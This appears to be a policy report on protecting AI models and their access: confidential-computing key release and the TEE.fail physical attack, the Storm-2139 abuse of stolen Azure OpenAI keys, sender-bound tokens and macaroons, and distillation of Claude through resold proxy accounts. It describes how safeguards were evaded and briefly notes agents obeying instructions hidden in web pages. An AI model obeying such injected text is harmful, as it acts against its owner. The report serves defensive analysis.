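| NVIDIA | B300 | Answering requests, adapted software | 1–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Answering requests, adapted software | about 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Answering requests, standard software | 30–40% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Answering many requests at once | 10–17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Repeatedly swapping models | 31–41% |
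| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training | 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean | H200 and B300 | Training | 18–32% |

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, which is close to the better half of its own results. An organisation that needs 100 servers in normal mode would need about 102 in confidential mode if it loses 2% of throughput, and about 154 if it loses 35%. None of these groups tested Gemini, but Google supplies Gemini's software and can adapt it to confidential mode once for all customers.

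### Approved machines, updates and outages

Before ordering the connected version of Gemini, a customer must buy and install the certified Dell machine, with the exact processors, memory and drives that Google lists. Customers cannot just install Gemini on the servers they already have.

Maintenance takes more care than on an ordinary server because the attestation covers the software and firmware. If an emergency repair changes a covered component, the key service withholds the key until someone has reviewed and approved the new version, according to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*. NVIDIA may also revoke an old driver, in which case a customer that has changed nothing must replace it before the machine can pass attestation again. Engineers also have less information for diagnosing faults. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's performance-tracing tools switch off much of their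 GPU tracing in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data.

If the key service is down or the approved values have expired, the model does not start. This protects the weights, but a hospital would have to plan for the model being unavailable. A machine that is already running can probably keep working through a short outage as long as nobody restarts it.

Air-gapped sites require more manual work. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* instructs customers to download the software elsewhere, carry it in on a portable drive and check that the files are intact. Attestation also needs fresh information from outside. Intel offers a verifier that runs locally, but it still gets its GPU reference values from NVIDIA's online service, so a site with no connection would need another way to bring them in.

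### When the customer owns the building

On 28 October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server defeat the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, including attestation. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) described the attack as cheap and fairly simple. This is a serious problem for key release because the key service relies only on the chips' signatures. If an attacker can forge an attestation, an unprotected machine can pass for an approved one and receive the key.

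Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeated that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position and, according to The Hacker News (2025), planned no fix. NVIDIA's blueprint also lists physical attacks among the threats it does not protect against.

This is a reasonable limit for a cloud data centre, where the cloud company guards the building and has a reputation to protect, and its clients mostly worry about a dishonest administrator or an intruder on the network. When Gemini runs on a customer's premises, the customer controls the doors, the cameras and the server itself, and is also the party the lock is meant to keep out. NVIDIA has named theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for model providers. Its design stops an owner who tries to read the weights through software, but is not guaranteed to stop one who opens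 the machine.

How much this matters depends on the customers. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. A Singaporean agency or a Japanese telecoms company has contracts to honour and little to gain from stealing a model it already uses. But an employee can leak a model without the customer deciding to, as happened with miqu, and an intelligence service might recruit a technician or break into a poorly guarded site. Each new site adds a holder to the leak formula. Encryption makes a leak at any one site much less likely than it was with LLaMA, but a single extraction could still make the model public.

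### Anthropic's design for rented data centres

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025), written alongside a longer paper with the security company Pattern Labs, describes a similar system for the data centres of Anthropic's compute providers. One server decrypts each user's request, prepares it for the model and encrypts it again. On the servers that run the model, only a small program called a loader can decrypt the requests and the weights. The loader passes both to the AI chips and encrypts the answers before they leave. A key server releases the keys only after the loader's machine proves it is running the right code.

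Most of the software that runs the model is outside the trusted part, so Anthropic's engineers can change it without endangering the weights. Routine updates should therefore cause less trouble than in a design that measures the whole software package. Any program the loader runs on the chips must carry a signature showing that several engineers have reviewed it.

Not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing, so Anthropic had to work around this limitation. Until they do, it relies on its compute providers to secure the buildings and the software that separates virtual machines. This still requires a lot of trust, but only in a few companies whose business includes securing data centres, whereas Google's offer extends that trust to every customer that runs Gemini on its own servers.

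Anthropic called the work an early sketch and did not promise a product. One of its ideas would address the missing control over users. The loader could refuse to run the model unless a safety classifier, a program that screens for harmful use, had approved the request. If the classifier ran inside the protected part of a customer's server, it could block some misuse without showing the prompts to the provider.

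## Stolen Azure OpenAI keys and tokens that only their owner can use

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service gives customers API access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. The service accepts only customers who meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria, and each must give an accurate name, location and contact details. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using some of these customers' accounts to make sexualised images of celebrities.

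Microsoft's incident team first found a single stolen API key and revoked it, but soon saw more customers' keys on an anonymous message board, Microsoft later recounted. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) attributes the thefts to a network Microsoft calls Storm-2139. The network gained access with keys that customers had left exposed in public, then resold that access. Some members built tools, and others supplied them to paying users, who made images with them.

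Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. When the court unsealed the filings on 10 January 2025, Microsoft lawyer Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the company had revoked the group's access and added safeguards.

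On 27 February, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. Microsoft accused the group of using stolen keys from July to September 2024 and producing thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent. Three of the users it sued had apparently made nothing that broke its content rules, so some people may only have wanted cheap access.

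Microsoft has not published a total for the losses. In its complaint, it claimed losses of "at least $5,000", but that is the threshold for suing under the US computer fraud law, not an estimate. For each of two copyright claims, Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 per violation for at least 2,500 violations, as an alternative to its actual losses. That comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim.

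All of these are still allegations. As of July 2026, Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a running list of the company's cases, recorded the seizure of the network's domains but no judgment against anyone. The same list reports prison sentences in Egypt for a phishing group that Microsoft acted against a month before it acted against this network.

### Why a copied key was enough

An Azure API key is a string of 52 random letters and digits. Even if each character has only 36 possible values, there are about 10⁸¹ possible keys, so nobody will guess one. But the key is a bearer credential, so anyone who copies it can use it. Microsoft had verified its customers' identities but did not tie each request to the verified customer.

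The registered customer therefore bore the consequences. Microsoft says the thieves used up balances that customers had paid for. Its customer agreement makes the licence nontransferable and holds the customer responsible for any use that breaks the terms. Microsoft also monitors requests for patterns of abuse. When its staff confirm a case, they email the customer, even if a thief is using the key. The customer may lose access if the abuse is severe or continues.

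Revoking a stolen key stopped the thieves from using it, but also cut off the customer's own software until someone installed a new key, and the thieves could switch to another customer's key. Microsoft says the misuse would have continued past September if it had not replaced the stolen credentials.

Microsoft needed evidence from outside its customer records to find the people responsible. Labels that its service attaches to images helped investigators trace the origin of many images. After the seizure, members of the network began to blame each other and sent tips to Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft says the tips helped it name defendants.

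Customers could already use tokens from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, instead of keys, and Microsoft advised them to do so for software in regular use. But keys were the default for most Azure services, and a developer who accepted the default had a long-lasting secret that had to be kept out of every file, log and code sample.

### How many AI keys leak

Many developers fail to do that. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, scans public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024 and about 4.5% of the 28.6 million new secrets of all kinds found that year.

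Part of the growth comes from people publishing more code. Public commits rose by about 43% in 2025, to 1.94 billion, while secrets of all kinds rose by 34%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The Hacker News (2026) called the rise in secrets the largest single-year jump on record, which is true of the total but not of the rate per commit. The number of AI keys rose both in total and per commit, with about 27% more per commit.

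The figure is a poor guide to how many keys a thief could use at any moment. Some owners cancel a key soon after it leaks, and a key for a small AI service may be worth little. But a scan of public GitHub misses keys in private code, chat messages and stolen files. GitHub's Push Protection feature blocks many secrets before publication, but GitGuardian found that keys from newer vendors are much more likely to get past it. GitGuardian also sent 2.5 million free alerts in 2025 to people who had published a secret, and it says that repairs are not keeping up with leaks.

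### One request, with and without binding

A better way of binding keys to their owners has to work without a person present. Ansari points out that identity checks on training usually concern large, identifiable customers with long jobs, whereas checks on the use of a model must handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them written by programs. A program can identify itself by signing each request.

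Suppose a clinic's server asks a hosted model to summarise a letter. With the bearer tokens that Jones and Hardt standardised, the exchange goes like this:

1. The clinic's server proves its identity to the provider's token service and receives a token. The token states what it permits and when it expires, and the token service has signed it.
2. The clinic's server sends the letter to the model over an encrypted connection, with the token attached.
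3. The model server checks that the token is genuine, is still valid and covers this model. Then it answers.

A thief who copies a token from a log file passes the same checks as the owner. Jones and Hardt recommended that such tokens last an hour or less, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. An ordinary API key often works until someone cancels it.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession*, set out a sender-constrained alternative known as DPoP. The clinic's server creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and can show anyone the public key, which checks them. The exchange then changes:

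1. When the clinic's server asks for a token, it proves that it holds the private key. The token service puts a hash of the public key (a short digest that no other key will match in practice) into the token before signing it.
2. For each request, the clinic's server writes a short proof and signs it with the private key.
3. It sends the letter, the token and the proof, which includes the public key.
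4. The model server makes the usual checks on the token and then checks the proof against both the token and the request.

If d is the private key, P the public key, T the token and h the hash function, the signature in the proof is

σ = Sign_d(method, address, time, identifier, P, h(T)).

The method and address give the request's type and destination. The identifier is new each time, so the server can recognise a repeat. The model server checks that σ is valid under P, that h(P) is the value inside the token, that h(T) matches the token it received, that the method and address fit the request, and that the time is recent.

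A thief with only a copy of T cannot make a signature that is valid under P. If he makes his own key pair, d′ and P′, his signature is valid under P′, but h(P′) does not match the hash in the token. He cannot change that hash either, because doing so would break the token service's signature.

Mutual TLS also restricts a token to its owner, but at the level of the connection. TLS encrypts ordinary web traffic, and normally only the website presents a certificate. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) has the clinic's server present one too and sign part of the opening exchange with its private key. The token contains a hash of that certificate. If a thief connects with a different certificate, or with none, the model server rejects the token.

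A DPoP proof does not cover the body of a request, so a thief who captured both the token and a fresh proof could briefly send a different body to the same address, unless the server remembers which proof identifiers it has seen. With mutual TLS, the signature belongs to one connection and can't be used on another. But many companies end the encrypted connection at a separate machine that distributes traffic, which then has to pass the certificate details on reliably.

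| What the thief has | Bearer token | DPoP | Mutual TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | Can use it until it expires | Rejected | Rejected |
| The token and one fresh proof | No proof needed | May get in briefly at the same address | The signature does not work on a new connection |
| The token and the private key | No private key needed | Can use it until it expires | Can use it until it expires |
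| Control of the clinic's server | Can use it | Can have the server sign | Can connect through the server |

### What binding leaves open

The last row describes the most serious gap. A thief who controls the clinic's server can make it sign requests for him without stealing the private key. Special hardware can keep the key from being copied, but it will still sign whatever the compromised software passes to it. Binding still limits the thief, because he has to stay inside the clinic's network, where someone may notice him, and he loses access when the clinic cleans the machine.

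The credential used to request a bound token needs protection as well. If the clinic's server proves its identity to the token service with a password and the thief steals that password, he can request a new token bound to his own key. Developers can also leak a private key the same way they leak an API key, by saving it with their code.

DPoP and mutual TLS also make more work for legitimate users. A student can paste an API key into a script and have an answer within a minute. With DPoP, she needs software that creates keys, keeps an accurate clock and signs every request, and with mutual TLS, she has to renew certificates. A two-person company may not have the staff for this that a bank already has. The provider could handle much of the work in the software libraries it gives to developers.

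### Credentials for programs, and who offers them

Short-lived workload credentials remove the need for a stored password. A workload is a running program, and the platform it runs on confirms its identity. When a program on a rented cloud machine needs a model, it requests a token from the cloud that lasts perhaps an hour. A program on another company's platform can similarly exchange a signed statement from that platform for a token. Developers don't handle a permanent secret in either case, so they have none to leave in the code.

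A credential that leaks at a random moment has, on average, half its life left. A thief could therefore use a key that its owner replaces every 90 days for an average of 45 days, but an hour-long token for only 30 minutes, which is 1/2,160 as long. An attacker who is already waiting for a token may need only a minute, but most one-hour tokens that end up in public code would expire before anyone found them.

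By the start of 2026 the large clouds offered this for AI models, while support for bound tokens was patchy:

- **Microsoft** accepts Entra tokens for Azure OpenAI, and a program running on Azure can get them without a stored secret. Customers can switch API keys off. The tokens are normally bearer tokens.
- **Google** issues short-lived tokens for the models on its cloud and accepts workload identities from other platforms. For AI agents hosted there it has introduced tokens bound to a certificate.
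- **Amazon** has customers of Bedrock, its service for hosted models, sign requests with a secret that never travels with them, and the secret can be temporary. In 2025 it added simple API keys, some of them long-lasting, because developers find them easier.
- **OpenAI** uses bearer keys as the standard way into its own API. It has run a beta programme in which business customers can require a client certificate as well.
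- **Anthropic** built its own API around keys too, but customers can reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds with those companies' short-lived credentials.

Amazon's signed requests resemble DPoP but protect less against leaks. The customer and Amazon share the same secret, and anyone who finds a permanent one in public code can use it to sign requests from anywhere. None of these companies appears to have made DPoP the normal way to call a model.

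### The capability argument for tokens that can change hands

Some computer security researchers think the ability to pass a token on can be a strength, although it has looked like a defect so far. They work with capabilities, which descend from the tickets in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a thing and gives its holder permission to use it.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) answers several standard objections to this design, including the claim that access by capability cannot be revoked. Alice can give Bob a capability to an intermediary that forwards his requests, then shut the intermediary down when she wants to end his access. She doesn't have to find Bob's copy or cancel anyone else's access.

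They also argued that lists of permitted users create a danger that the computer scientist Norm Hardy called the confused deputy in 1988. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates code, with permission to write to a directory that also held a company's billing records. A user told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records. The system had checked which program was writing to the file, but not on whose authority. Under a capability design, the user would have had to give the compiler permission to write to the billing file, which he did not have himself.

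An AI agent with its owner's full login is in much the same position as that compiler. If the agent follows instructions hidden in a web page, every service it contacts accepts its requests as the owner's. Binding the login to the agent's machine doesn't prevent this, because the requests come from the right machine. An agent that only has permission to read one calendar can do much less damage when someone tricks it.

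Defenders of capabilities add that banning delegation is often futile. If Alice can't give Bob a limited token, she can relay his requests herself or tell him her password. The password gives him all her access, and the logs then record his actions as hers.

These arguments do not justify the kind of keys that Storm-2139 used. Miller, Yee and Shapiro distinguished capabilities that are just strings of data from those that a system passes only along connections it already controls, and they made their strongest claims about the second kind. An API key is the first kind, a string that anyone can post on a message board. It also usually grants broad access for a long time, whereas the case for letting people pass tokens on depends on the tokens being narrow, time-limited and easy to cancel. A customer whose software only generated text would have lost far less if its leaked key had not also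 worked for images.

### How a macaroon gets narrower

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that any holder can restrict before passing it on, by adding conditions called caveats. The token relies on HMAC, a keyed hash that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can work out the key from the code, or produce the right code without the key.

The provider has a secret key k and gives the token an identifier, id. It computes

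s₀ = HMAC(k, id)

and gives the holder id and s₀. To add a first caveat c₁, such as "text models only", the holder uses s₀ as the key and computes

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁).

Adding a second caveat c₂, such as "expires at 18:00", gives s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂). The holder then passes on id, both caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The recipient can add a third caveat the same way, but can't remove the second, because that would require s₁, which can't be recovered from s₂. When the provider receives the token, it recalculates the codes from k, compares the last one with the token's code and checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

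The holder can do all this without contacting the provider, so restricting a token is quick enough to do for a single task. With API keys, a customer generally has to ask the provider for a new key with fewer permissions, if the provider offers such keys.

A macaroon is still a bearer token, so a thief can use a stolen copy for anything its caveats allow. But a caveat can require another service to confirm, for example, that the person using the token has just logged in as a clinic employee. The clinic can then lend a narrow permission and still tie it to a known person.

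### A day's permission for an AI agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to software that acts for people. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "log in with" buttons, with three linked credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies and describes the agent, and a delegation token states what this user allows this agent to do. A service can check all three to see that a program is acting and for whom.

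Suppose Ana, a researcher, wants an agent to translate survey answers. She allows it to spend $20 on one text model until 18:00 tomorrow. The exchange could run as follows:

1. Ana logs in to the model provider and approves the three limits.
2. The provider issues a delegation token that names her account and the agent and contains the limits.
3. The agent sends the token with each request. The provider checks the model and the time, and reserves the most the request could cost before running it.
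4. If the agent hires a helper program, it passes on a narrower token with a limit of $5.
5. At 18:00 the tokens stop working. Ana can cancel them earlier without changing her password or stopping her other programs.

The spending limit takes more work to enforce than the other two because the server has to keep a running total, whereas it can read the model and the time from each request. If the agent gives five helpers $5 each, their limits add up to $25, so the provider must also charge every request against Ana's $20. Reserving the cost of each request in advance prevents several helpers from spending the same remaining money at once.

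If the token leaks after the agent has spent $12, a thief can get at most $8 worth of text before the deadline. A thief with Ana's ordinary API key could use any model her key covered, up to the limit on her account, until somebody noticed. The provider could also bind the token to the agent's private key, which would make a stolen copy useless. The agent would then have to request a new token for each helper, or vouch for the helper's key, instead of passing its own token on.

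A spending cap limits the bill more than the harm. OpenAI charges four cents for a standard DALL·E 3 image, so $20 buys 500 images, more than enough to make fake nudes of one person. Ana's choice of a text-only model protects against that kind of misuse better than her budget does.

People also tend to give instructions that a server can't check, such as "don't spend too much". South and colleagues propose using software to translate these into explicit permissions, which the user can inspect before the agent starts. The translation could be wrong, and a user who approves twenty translations a day may stop reading them. But the user can at least see a mistake in a written limit in advance, and the limit expires with the token.

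## Resold Claude accounts and holders who lend their access

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly using its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best-known of the three.

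Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The developers got access through proxy services, which run many accounts and resell access to them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, help from other firms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the match. But OpenAI gave the House Select Committee on China a similar account. Just Security quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect answers for training and used third-party routers to get round OpenAI's restrictions.

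When TechInformed covered the accusations, none of the three companies had replied publicly. China's Ministry of Commerce later answered a related charge, that Moonshot had distilled US models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, in CSET's translation, says that the US accusations lack evidence and that many American companies train on Chinese models too. It also says that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones, which would leave little time for copying. The February disclosure weakens that last argument somewhat, because MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release during MiniMax's campaign.

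The practice continued after the disclosure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese developers. It counts over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and over 23 million by Moonshot between May and July. In a June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic had reported 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so their totals cannot be added, but Alibaba's daily average rose from about 640,000 to 1.6 million. Caixin Global (2026) reported in September that three US agencies had named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and the three from February, and had called distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy.

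### How answers can copy a model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The developer collects prompts x₁, x₂ and so on, with the teacher's answers y₁, y₂ and so on, and adjusts the student's parameters θ to make

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

as small as possible. Here p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the student would give the teacher's answer to that prompt. The formula does not contain the teacher's weights, so anyone who can ask enough questions can copy part of a model's ability without ever having the file.

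Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model. By that standard, 150,000 exchanges with Claude would be a modest supplement, while 13 million could be a very large training set. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges is not enough to judge how large that part is, because it also depends on how many of the answers the developers used and what else they trained on.

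Distillation also makes revoking access less effective. Anthropic can close an account immediately, but the buyer keeps the answers Claude has already given. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models. If those models were trained on Claude's answers, anyone can now copy files that contain some of Claude's abilities, and Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over.

### The ownership ban of September 2025

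Anthropic had tightened its rules for Chinese companies less than six months before the disclosure. Its terms barred customers in China, but some Chinese companies signed up through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation, wherever it operates, that companies in unsupported regions control through ownership. This includes organisations that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups the change could affect.

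Anthropic argued that authorities in countries such as China can compel these companies to share data or work with intelligence services, even if their staff abroad would prefer not to. It also mentioned distillation. The rule can shut out people whose own circumstances have not changed. If a Chinese group buys a software firm in Singapore, the firm's programmers lose access to Claude.

An ownership rule is harder to check than a country rule. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm. The Beijing company controls both, but its indirect stake in the software firm is only 36%. Anthropic's wording about control suggests that the firm would lose access, but Anthropic would first have to discover the chain of ownership. The rule mostly affects companies that sign up under their own names. Alibaba's campaign, as Anthropic describes it, began months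 after the ban and used fraudulent accounts.

### What the buyers get

Developers who want training data are only some of the customers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) draws on Zilan Qian's research on this market and lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the buyers. Some pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can offer these discounts because they collect free sign-up credits, split one subscription among several people and sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. Some resellers also charge for a frontier model and supply a cheaper one.

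*Real Money, Fake Models* measured how often this last trick might occur. The researchers began with papers from two large 2024 AI conferences and found 92 projects whose public code called a language model through an API. Twenty-one of these used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other code that used the same services, and reached a total of 17 services and 187 research papers.

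The researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 combinations. For each combination, they sent a set of test questions and used a program to compare the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 (45.83%), the closest match was not the model on sale. When the researchers tried the program on six setups of their own, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest combinations would produce less than one false alarm on average.

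Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, cites the figure as evidence that buyers cannot take a model's identity on trust. It supports that point, but it is not an estimate for the whole market, because the original study chose three services for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. In six of the failures, the answers matched a weaker model. For example, two services sold GPT-5 but returned answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In four, the answers matched a larger or newer model from the same company, and in one they matched another version of the right model. A programmer might be pleased to get GPT-5 for the price of GPT-5-mini, but a scientist would publish results under the wrong model's name.

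All three services passed the identity test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions averaged 37% through them, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The researchers suspect that the services cut the model's thinking time to save money. Price had no measurable relation to the loss of accuracy. Buyers also had little hope of a refund, because 15 of the 17 services had anonymous operators and four had closed by the time the paper came out.

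Sales of users' conversations also fund some of the discount. Anthropic says proxy operators often save conversations without their users' knowledge, and that developers buy them for training. It also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly sending some of their customers' requests to Claude and keeping the answers. One engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi model, exposed internal code and working passwords from several companies to Anthropic, an American firm.

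### Theft and lending

A sender-constrained token stops a thief who has copied it, but not a reseller who relays requests through his own account, because his server signs each request. Some proxy networks rely partly on keys stolen from other companies, and sender-constrained tokens still help against those. But a provider cannot ban relaying altogether, since a shop's customer-service chatbot also forwards strangers' questions under the shop's account. A signature can't distinguish the shop from the reseller because it doesn't show who the strangers are or what the provider has allowed.

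### Making a lent credential expensive

Cryptographers have long looked for ways to make holders unwilling to share their credentials. In 2001 Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published an anonymous credential system that lets a user prove many times that she has a permission, without revealing who she is or letting anyone link one use to another. Anonymity makes lending more tempting, since nobody can trace a lent credential to its owner. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya therefore made the credential depend on a secret that its owner would not want to give away.

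In simplified form, each user has one master secret, x. When she registers with an organisation, she gets a pseudonym

P = aˣbˢ mod n,

where a, b and n are the organisation's public numbers and s is a random number that she keeps secret. Because s hides x, two organisations cannot tell that they are dealing with the same person. To grant her a credential, the organisation gives her a prime number e and a number c that satisfy

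cᵉ = P·d mod n,

where d is another public number. Only the organisation can calculate c, because doing so requires the prime factors of n. When she uses the credential, she gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she knows x, s, c and e without revealing them.

A friend who wants to use the credential on his own needs the holder's secret x, and the system can discourage her from sharing it in two ways. With all-or-nothing sharing, x also unlocks every other credential she has in the system, so a person who lends her library card lends her driving licence too. The other method ties x to something valuable outside the system, such as the key to her bank account. She encrypts the bank key so that x can unlock it, proves that she encrypted the right key, and allows the encrypted key to be published. Anyone who learns x can then empty her account.

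This would discourage a student from giving her Claude credential to a stranger, but it would not deter a reseller, because the scheme penalizes only people who share x. The reseller makes the proof on his own computer and forwards only the text of the answer, so his bank key stays safe. Customers of a hosted model want answers, which they can get from him without x.

A lender who relays other people's requests has to stay involved. His computer has to be running because every request goes through it, and he loses all his customers at once if the provider cuts him off. But the provider has to notice the relaying first, which is difficult when it cannot link one request to the next. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya allowed for an agreed third party to reveal the identity of a user who breaks the rules, but this helps only after someone has spotted the abuse. A provider that wants to detect abuse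 by counting each holder's requests has to give up some of the holders' anonymity.

### One account per person

Personhood credentials, which Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed in 2024, reduce anonymity only enough for a service to count each person's accounts. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person and gives each person at most one credential. The holder can then use a different pseudonym with each online service, and the services and issuer can't link these pseudonyms, even by working together.

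One way to build this is to give each person a secret k and calculate the pseudonym as F(k, service), where F is a function whose results look random to anyone without k. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at Anthropic but a different one at OpenAI. If Anthropic allows one account per pseudonym, she cannot open a second account or return under a new email address after a ban. A network of 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 people's credentials and would permanently lose one with each ban.

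People can still rent out their credentials. Uren reports that when fake documents fail, agents already travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass identity checks in person. Someone who never planned to use Claude loses little if Anthropic bans her. Adler and colleagues accept that people will steal and transfer credentials, and they want issuers to take steps against it. They also expect several issuers, so a person could get a credential from each and open several accounts despite a limit of one per credential.

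The credential also omits much of what Anthropic wants to know. An Alibaba engineer would pass because they are a real person, unless the issuer also certified nationality or employer, which would reduce the holder's privacy. Companies are also hard to cover, since a business may need thousands of automated requests that do not belong to any one employee. People the issuers fail to serve, such as refugees without documents, could lose access to every service that requires a credential.

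### Limits, detection and liability

Limiting people to one account each restricts resale only if each person's use is also limited. The table uses Anthropic's figures to show how widely the campaigns spread their traffic, and how many people each campaign would have needed if everyone had one account with an illustrative limit of 200 exchanges a day.

| Campaign | Exchanges a day | Accounts | Exchanges per account a day | People needed at 200 a day |
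|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, average from 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 | 25,000 | 26 | 3,200 |
| Alibaba, at its later peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 15,000 |
| Moonshot, requests relayed over ten days | 30,000 | 5,380 | 6 | 150 |

Not every account was active every day, so the busiest ones handled more requests than average. Even so, a limit of 200 requests a day would hardly have affected Moonshot's relay, which needed only about six a day from each account. Combined with personhood credentials, the same limit would have forced Alibaba to find thousands of willing people, but Moonshot could have managed with 150. A programmer whose AI agent sends a request every few seconds would reach the limit within a morning.

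Behavioural detection relies on patterns across accounts, because a request for help with data analysis that looks harmless on its own may be one of tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic used such patterns to detect MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But when Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts in the later Alibaba campaign, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

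Detection methods can also flag honest accounts, and even a low error rate can affect many people. Suppose that 24,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are fraudulent, and that a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of honest accounts. It would flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and 99,760 honest ones, so about four out of five flagged users would have done nothing wrong. Evidence that links accounts to each other, such as a shared payment card, can make detection more accurate. A provider can also ask flagged users for proof of identity before banning them, which is slower but fairer.

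The companies that buy the answers could be held liable. In its June letter, Anthropic urged the US government to penalise them and noted that Alibaba is listed in New York and does business in the United States. Uren thinks this is more promising than chasing individual accounts, but doubts that Washington will risk its relations with China. The government did not go through with a plan, reported by Reuters, to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist. Suing the people who lent their names would achieve even less, since many of them could not pay damages.

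If these measures fail, providers may give fewer people access. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects distillation to bring stricter identity checks and more political conditions on access, because a developer cannot easily earn back its research costs if rivals can copy each model within six months. He thinks much of the harm would fall on start-ups, ordinary users and governments outside the United States. He also notes that many employees of AI companies consider distillation a problem they could fix with better monitoring, in which case such restrictions would be excessive.

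### Lawful users in unsupported countries

Many of the people these rules shut out want Claude for ordinary work. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes academics and engineers in China who prefer Claude to local models for writing code. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had military uses.

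Anthropic's argument that a government can force its country's companies to hand over data is strongest for large technology groups and weaker for a linguistics student in Shanghai who wants to sort survey answers. But Anthropic cannot easily tell her from someone posing as a student to distil its models. It has found that fraudsters often exploit its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and has tightened the checks on all three, so real students also have to prove more.

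*Real Money, Fake Models* does not treat buying from a shadow API as misconduct in itself. It suggests that providers sponsor access for academics, that scientists use open models where these are good enough, and that a coauthor in a supported country run the queries. The coauthor would also be lending her access, but under her own name, and she could tell the provider whose queries she was running.

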